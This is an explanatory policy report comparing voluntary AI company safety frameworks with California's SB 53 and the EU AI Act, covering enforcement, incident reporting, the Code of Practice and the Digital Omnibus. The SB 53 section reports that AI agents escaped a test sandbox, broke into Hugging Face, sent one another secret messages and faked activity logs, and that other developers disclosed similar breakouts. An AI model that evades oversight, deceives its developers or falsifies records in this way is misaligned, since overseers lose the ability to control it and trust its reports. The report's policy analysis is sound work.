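The state frontier laws mostly require things that the largest developers were already doing. CSIS found that the states' heavier proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Critics often call such laws both harmless and useless. A law is useless only if every company it covers already does what it requires, those companies would continue without it, and the legal duty gives nobody anything to enforce. To be harmless as well, it must leave the practice no worse than before. There is least evidence on enforcement, because the only American frontier statute in force is less than a year old.

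### What companies were already doing

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks and, as Tech Monitor reported, to end work on any model whose risks they could not mitigate. The frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies had signed by then.

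The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, graded the original 16 that month in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. The grades are one group's reading of public documents, made just after the deadline. But at the end of the year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) still found only 12 published frameworks for their paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They named six signatories without one, including Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

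Those six are all small or based outside the United States, and California's law probably covers few of them, if any. The large American developers had all published frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These companies would therefore already have complied with an American bill that only required large developers to publish a framework.

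The claim is much weaker for what the frameworks contain. Stelling and her co-authors, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two other researchers checked the scores for consistency. The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

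The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what the frameworks state, so a careful company scores badly if its document is short, and a company with detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The most common weakness was vague wording, which is a problem whatever the standard. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise.

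A comparison that Stelling and other researchers published in April 2025 seems to point the other way. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, though they cautioned that a match was not evidence of compliance. Both results can be true, because a single sentence about outside testing counts as a match but would earn a low score in the ratings. People who argue that a bill merely writes down existing practice tend to cite evidence that some companies do each thing, but they need evidence that every covered company does.

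There is a similar gap between what companies promised the White House in 2023 and what they have publicly shown they did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each from 16 companies, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

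A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, so 17% is probably too low. Some signatories also developed few models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Frontier bills cover companies of that size, so the average for all 16 overstates how much such a bill would change.

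The most recent survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts assigned grades without fixed weights, and the organisers averaged them. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. One of the experts founded Encode, a group that backed SB 53. Even so, the index's grades put the five big American developers in nearly the same order as SaferAI's scores.

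| Developer | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |

### Whether they would have carried on

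In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The new version also added, among other things, a commitment to outside audits.

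Other developers had moved in the same direction. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the grading panel, went further, commenting on the institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The changed documents show that the companies have kept that option open, which is worrying, but they don't show that the companies intend to use it.

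The companies' reason is serious, and it also supports legislation. A developer that would keep a burdensome promise if its competitors did the same needs a rule that binds them all, which a statute can provide and a company policy cannot. But none of the state laws requires anyone to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. California still has no such replacement for pledges to pause, although SB 53 had been in force for six months by then.

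Developers have also released models without the safety report they had led people to expect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model and its test results, until some weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. It published one in August.

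xAI changed its framework too. The draft contained specific danger thresholds, and the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after becoming more transparent in 2024. No American frontier statute was in force in 2025, so that year gives the best available picture of purely voluntary practice. But it is only one year, and SB 53 was already moving through the legislature for much of it.

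None of the five largest American developers has withdrawn its framework, but most have loosened the demanding parts. This differs from the invented example used earlier to explain baselines, in which developers dropped out of a voluntary practice at a fixed rate. An analyst should therefore expect frameworks to remain in place without a law, but any promise that would delay a release to weaken within a year or two. Against that baseline, a bill that makes companies keep their present safeguards adds more than one that requires only publication, because without a law the safeguards would erode while publication would continue almost unchanged.

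### Breaches, reports and penalties since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

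The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said that the safety report had clarified it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range independence and relied on proxies.

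No court or official has publicly decided who was right, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. But the dispute was over the new duty to follow a framework, not whether anyone had been misled. It also exposed the duty's main weakness, which is that a developer accused of breaking its framework can cite its own unclear drafting as a defence. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor: "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

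OpenAI's framework came up again in July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework requires safeguards to be in place before OpenAI continues developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved looked "awfully like" they had met that level, and Johnston agreed. If they had, and OpenAI continued development without the safeguards, it would have breached SB 53 even though nobody was hurt.

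A month later, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical threshold. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This is the clearest sign since January that a framework can slow a developer down. It is hard to say whether the law had anything to do with the pause. The framework required the same thing before it was legally binding, and by August OpenAI had an embarrassing break-in to explain.

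The duty to report incidents did not lead to a report on the July break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it was arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but that it would be harder to show that the break-in demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

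The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is therefore too broad. The evidence of deception also became stronger after Snow spoke, when METR's investigators reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Whether risk increased is still an open question, but the case for a report was stronger in September than in July.

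The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether its safeguards or its response had been adequate. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of them triggered that law, SB 53. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

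Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports developers have filed. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures, which will be the first public count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

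California has announced no penalties under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, with no public result so far. After eleven months in one state, the whole record is two public accusations, one announced investigation and an unknown number of confidential reports. This cannot show that SB 53 works, but it is too early to conclude that it doesn't, because American agencies commonly take longer than eleven months to bring a first case under a new statute.

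The penalty is unlikely to deter a large developer by itself. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum for a violation equals about ten and a half minutes of sales. Delaying an important model by a few days could easily cost more. If the duty changes conduct at the largest companies, it is probably because an investigation can bring out internal documents and a proven breach would help a plaintiff in a negligence case.

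The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use but does not mention manipulation, so the EU's rules probably account for part of the change. The institute also found that the fuller documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

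The table's overall grades did not generally improve after SB 53 took effect. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents in the second edition, so a company could lose marks there while improving its framework.

The legislators who wrote these laws do not seem to think they are enough. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores (who wrote New York's RAISE Act) and an Illinois representative asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. They had already turned one set of promises into duties, and were now asking for new promises on a subject those duties did not cover. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce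 bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development.

### Whether the duty makes practice worse

A statute could fix a practice in place before anyone knows whether it is a good one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as a dilemma, since acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 responds by letting developers design their own safety practices and by collecting evidence for later laws.

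So far the law has not stopped companies from rewriting their frameworks. They can do so because the law leaves the content to them, but that also lets a weak framework satisfy it. Legislators can't easily avoid this trade-off. If they had written the median framework of 2025 into law, they would have fixed a standard that scored 18% when the best existing answers together scored 54%.

The incident rules, by contrast, are written in detail, and events made them outdated within seven months. The legislature must vote again to change them. The obvious remedy is to let an agency adjust the definitions, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. They would also require reports when a model is stolen or control of it is lost, even if nobody has been harmed.

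A second worry is that legal duties discourage companies from learning about risks. SB 53 requires developers to summarize only the internal-risk assessments they actually make, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a rule of this kind gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make fewer detailed promises in their frameworks.

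Anthropic's documents are the best evidence of that effect. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. The legal document was less comprehensive, as critics of codification would predict, so Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy instead. That policy still earned the best framework grade in the 2026 index.

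But if the compliance framework is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic's more ambitious promises remain voluntary, and it could drop its unilateral pause in February without changing its legal obligations. A judge might decide that both documents together make up the company's framework. Until one does, other developers can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document, and an analyst should check which document a bill would make binding before concluding that it would enforce a company's published promises.

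The remaining worry is that established companies want rules because rules hamper newcomers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, after the July break-in, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune reported the request alongside the suspicion that tougher rules could protect established companies from competitors. Anthropic had earlier published a model law. A company can have a selfish reason for supporting a sensible rule, so motives matter less here than who has to pay.

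During the debate on SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for the heavier duties, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The enacted law raised it to $500 million, so start-ups are exempt from most of the law. Anthropic's proposal also applied only to the largest developers, which does not fit well with the claim that the company wants to burden its smaller rivals.

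Nobody appears to have published a measured figure for what SB 53 costs a developer. The Future of Privacy Forum reports critics' view that the requirements could be unduly burdensome but gives no amount. Judging by the known requirements, the cost is probably modest. An incident report needs little more than a date and a short description, and the large developers were already paying people to write frameworks and model reports, so the law's cost is only what it adds to that work. Illinois's annual audits will probably be the largest addition when they begin in 2028, and no price is available for them either.

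The cost of complying, like that of voluntary testing, is largely fixed, so it weighs most on small developers. The revenue threshold therefore matters more than the exact cost. If complying meant hiring ten employees at $500,000 each, a developer just reaching the $500 million threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them. Without a threshold, a laboratory earning $50 million would spend 10%.

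## What the EU AI Act added to existing European law

The EU already had detailed rules on personal data, dangerous products and online platforms when it adopted the AI Act. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, unlike a directive, which each state must first write into its own law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have started in stages since then.

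### The law before the Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers developers that train models on personal data. In March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The highest fines under the GDPR are 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for general-purpose models under the Act.

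Under a 2019 directive, EU copyright law already let anyone copy works they could lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the owner had reserved the right. Product law required makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to show that their products met EU safety requirements before selling them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) required the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation into X over its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

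A 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. The AI Act extends that protection to workers who report breaches of the Act. EU law still does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model. But the Act requires developers to reduce certain risks, so a danger that was lawful in 2024 may now be a breach.

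Liability law is also about to change, because member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like American product liability, the 1985 directive did not require proof of carelessness, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the question that Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

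The new directive also makes cases easier to prove. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could therefore help an injured patient win compensation, even if no official acted on it.

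Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A hospital that lost money after a break-in would have to rely on national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act has applied to companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU since 2 August 2025, wherever they are based. Developers of models that were already on sale have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

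The table compares these duties with European law and common practice in mid-2024, when legislators adopted the Act.

| Duty | Head | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model within two weeks | New duty | No authority kept a register of such models |
| Keep technical documentation ready for officials | Mostly new duty | Developers published some of this by choice but owed regulators nothing |
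| Inform companies that build products on the model | Mostly formalised practice | Developers already wrote documentation for customers |
| Have a copyright policy | Restated duty to respect reservations, new duty to have a policy | The 2019 directive already protected owners who had reserved their rights |
| Publish a summary of the training content | New duty | Most large developers kept this secret |
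| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Formalised practice for the largest developers | They already ran such tests |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Formalised practice for weapons and cyberattacks, largely new duty for other risks | Company frameworks rarely covered manipulation or fundamental rights |
| Report serious incidents | New duty | Older laws covered data breaches and failures of certain products and services |
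| Secure the model and its hardware | Restated duty for personal data, otherwise mostly formalised practice | The GDPR already required security for personal data |

Article 53 exempts most open-source models from both documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that publishes weights still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

The copyright duty could also apply to copying done outside Europe. In the Act's preamble, legislators wrote that anyone selling a model in the EU should respect copyright owners' reservations of rights, even if the training happened elsewhere. This would be a fairly important new duty for a developer that copied European books onto servers in Texas. But copyright normally depends on the law of the country where the copying happens, and a preamble cannot create a duty by itself. A court might well decide that such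 a developer needs only a policy for complying with the copyright law that already applied to it.

The Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk goes furthest beyond American law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of systemic risk, including disasters involving chemicals, pathogens, radiation or nuclear material, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it wrote, however modest, whereas Article 55 of the Act lets officials decide that the developer's measures are inadequate. The closest American equivalent was the duty of reasonable care in the vetoed SB 1047.

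### The Code of Practice

Article 55 contains few details. Independent experts supplied more in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models.

Signing the Code is optional. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Commission officials say most of the relevant providers have signed.

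A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it meets them in another way. Commission guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials now expect providers to have signed or to have complied with the Code's three chapters by other means. A company that refuses to sign can therefore choose its methods but will have difficulty defending a standard well below the Code's.

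Signing the code of practice doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the Act. Manufacturers that follow the EU's "harmonised" standards are legally presumed to comply, but codes of practice create no such presumption. Legislators confirmed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the Commission can't make this one compulsory by decree.

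The Act does not require third-party evaluations, as CSIS notes, but the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model. A developer can skip the test only if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

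The first exception, for similar models, makes sense for minor updates, but the developer decides whether a model is similar enough. The second, for developers who cannot find evaluators, depends on a small supply, which a developer could reduce further by offering low fees or awkward terms. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and an official who suspected that it had not searched seriously could ask to see the correspondence. The rule is therefore stronger than a promise to "consider" outside testing. It is weaker than the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, although the Code's evaluators test the model itself and not just the company's compliance.

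### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not fine anyone during the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order measures to reduce risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California. Refusing a request or obstructing an evaluation is enough for a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

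A dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model shows why the power to demand access matters. According to Stan, European officials spent months before June asking for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission its own new model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that from August the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Compulsory access formalises what OpenAI was already doing, but it would be a real change for a developer that preferred to decline.

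Officials have so far used these powers gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal measures for cases where talks fail. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had received none because they had already been in close talks with officials.

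OpenAI and the other signatories had agreed in the Code to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. That rule covers much more than SB 53's, since it doesn't depend on a death, an injury or a heightened catastrophic risk. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. In July, Article 55 already required OpenAI to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to do so.

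By 31 July, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

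Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duties to testing once the developer has sold that model, or an earlier version of it, in Europe. If a court reads the exemption broadly, the Act would not cover the period before release, when developers know least about what a model can do.

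By early December the Commission had apparently not fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. It may lack the staff to move faster. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. For now, the Act affects developers mostly through the prospect that officials will use their large new powers.

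### High-risk systems and the older product rules

The Act's other large group of duties applies to "high-risk" AI systems, most of which don't involve frontier models. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that already needs an outside safety check.

For these products, legislators relied on the conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. European manufacturers have used this procedure for decades. The maker assesses simple products alone, but for riskier ones it must hire a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has approved. A product that passes carries the CE mark.

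Makers themselves assess most systems that are high-risk because of their use. A company that makes recruitment software, for example, will check it against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and register the system, and no official will approve it first. Makers of remote biometric identification systems, however, need a notified body's assessment unless they follow official standards in full.

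If the AI is part of a regulated product, its maker follows the procedure in the older product law and adds the AI requirements to it. The 2026 amendments linked the two more closely. Notified bodies already approved under product law can also assess AI if officials have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence, but they must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer that may certify its own product by following official standards can still do so if it also follows standards covering all the AI requirements.

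### A scan reader that already needed a certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, normally requires software that informs a diagnosis to have a certificate from a notified body. A hypothetical company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans would therefore already run a quality system, manage risks, compile clinical evidence and report accidents.

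| Subject | Already required for the device | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Certificate from a notified body | No separate certificate; the same body checks the AI requirements |
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence that the device works | Rules on the quality and representativeness of training data, and checks for bias |
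| Records | Technical file and complaints | Automatic logs of the system's operation, kept for at least six months |
| Human control | Instructions for safe use | A design that lets a trained person interpret, override or stop the system |
| Accuracy and security | Evidence for performance claims and protection against unauthorised access | Stated accuracy measures and defences against manipulated data |
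| Accidents | Reports of deaths and serious harm to health | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights only |
| Hospital | Mostly national rules | Competent staff to oversee the system, and retention of its logs |

The Act's most important additions are probably its rules on data. Suppose a company trained medical software almost entirely on scans of patients over 60. Before the Act, a thorough notified body would already have asked whether the software also worked for younger people, because clinical evidence has to fit the patients the device is meant for. A less thorough one might have accepted a good average result. Under the Act, the company must examine its training data for such gaps whether or not the notified body asks about them. This legal duty is new, but it would change little at a careful company.

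This short list may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law can replace the AI requirements because it protects people at least as well. For machinery, legislators have already removed most of the Act's direct effect. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The company also has a reason to sell the device soon, because the AI requirements will apply to devices like this one only from 2 August 2028. If it lawfully sells one unit before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. A patient scanned in 2031 could therefore depend on software that never had to meet the Act's rules on training data.

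### The Digital Omnibus

Those later dates come from Regulation 2026/1744, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Legislators moved those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, explaining that official standards and national authorities were not ready.

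Whether this was relief depends on the baseline.

| Change in the Omnibus | Compared with the rules that applied in July 2026 | Compared with the rules already enacted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses start in December 2027 | No change, since nobody owed these duties yet | Relief for 16 months |
| High-risk products start in August 2028 | No change | Relief for 12 months |
| Older systems get until December 2026 to mark AI-generated content | No change | Relief for four months |
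| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI, only to support their learning | Relief | Relief |
| The AI Office can inspect and fine the makers of some AI systems | New power | Partly a new power, since it was due to supervise some of these systems from August 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps | New duty | New duty |

The rule on staff training had applied since February 2025, so softening it clearly eased an existing burden. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package of digital proposals would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package includes changes to data protection and cookie rules, so that figure is far too high for the AI changes alone.

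The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains its cookie-banner estimate in full. It multiplies 10 million active websites by the 41% that show a banner and by a yearly cost of €400 each, which gives €1.64 billion a year. Website owners already pay that cost, while companies had not started paying most of the cost of the high-risk duties, beyond what they spent on preparing. Adding savings on current costs to savings on future costs is legitimate if the baseline is enacted law, which is the better forecast. But businesses may take "€5 billion in savings" to mean that their current costs will fall by that much.

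How much the delay saves a company depends on the baseline and on whether the company would have complied on time. Suppose the high-risk duties would cost an invented company €500,000 to set up and €300,000 a year to maintain. The delay saves it nothing compared with the rules that applied in July 2026, but compared with enacted law it avoids 16 months of running costs, or €400,000. It can also pay the set-up cost later, which is worth about €25,000 at 4% interest, or nothing if it had already spent the money. If it had only an even chance of complying on time because the standards were missing, the expected saving falls to about €212,000.

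The public's loss has to be measured against the same baseline as the company's savings. If the company would have complied in August 2026, job applicants lose 16 months of protection. If it would have ignored the law, they lose much less, but the company also saves much less. Noncompliance was a real possibility. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as the national contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A government that has not named its supervisor is unlikely to be checking recruitment software.

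Critics say the Commission counted only the savings. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that officials called the changes technical and offered a staff document instead of an impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that some amendments could make the law less certain. Both criticisms of the method are fair, but they don't show that the delay was a mistake, since companies can hardly prove compliance with unfinished standards. A full assessment could have compared the delay with keeping the date and issuing temporary guidance.

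### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Much of this conduct was already illegal. A 2024 EU directive classed sharing intimate material, including deepfakes, without consent as a crime (Newswav, *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes*). Member states have until June 2027 to write that directive into national law. An older directive makes producing and possessing child sexual abuse material a crime.

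Those criminal laws mainly cover people who make or share the images, and the ban extends the law to companies that supply the tools. A Commission review found a potential gap there because the Act's original prohibitions did not cover such systems, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the DSA mainly addresses how images spread on platforms. The Commission could investigate X under that law because X is a very large platform, but a small app that sells fake nudes by subscription and publishes nothing does not fall into that category.

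For an app built to undress people in images, the ban is new and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, which is accurate for such systems. A general image generator falls under a milder rule. Selling one is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. The preamble's examples of safeguards include filtering, refusal training and detection of abuse. Major developers already used many of these, so for them the rule mostly makes existing practice a legal requirement, with heavy fines for abandoning it.

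The rule is less clear for open models, whose developers cannot repair copies that others hold. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the model. This helps open developers after publication but does not excuse them from building in safeguards beforehand. A court will probably have to decide whether removing those safeguards with an hour of retraining is a "significant technical modification".

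The ban adds least against the people who make the images. It covers businesses and public bodies that use a system for this purpose, but not private, non-professional use, which the Act does not treat as deployment. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is outside the ban, and the 2024 directive requires a member state to prosecute only if the student makes the image public. The victim can still sue under national privacy or image law. For a business that shares such images, the ban adds a remedy to criminal law, and legislators reminded member states not to punish the same conduct twice.

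## Bills that replace or remove existing duties

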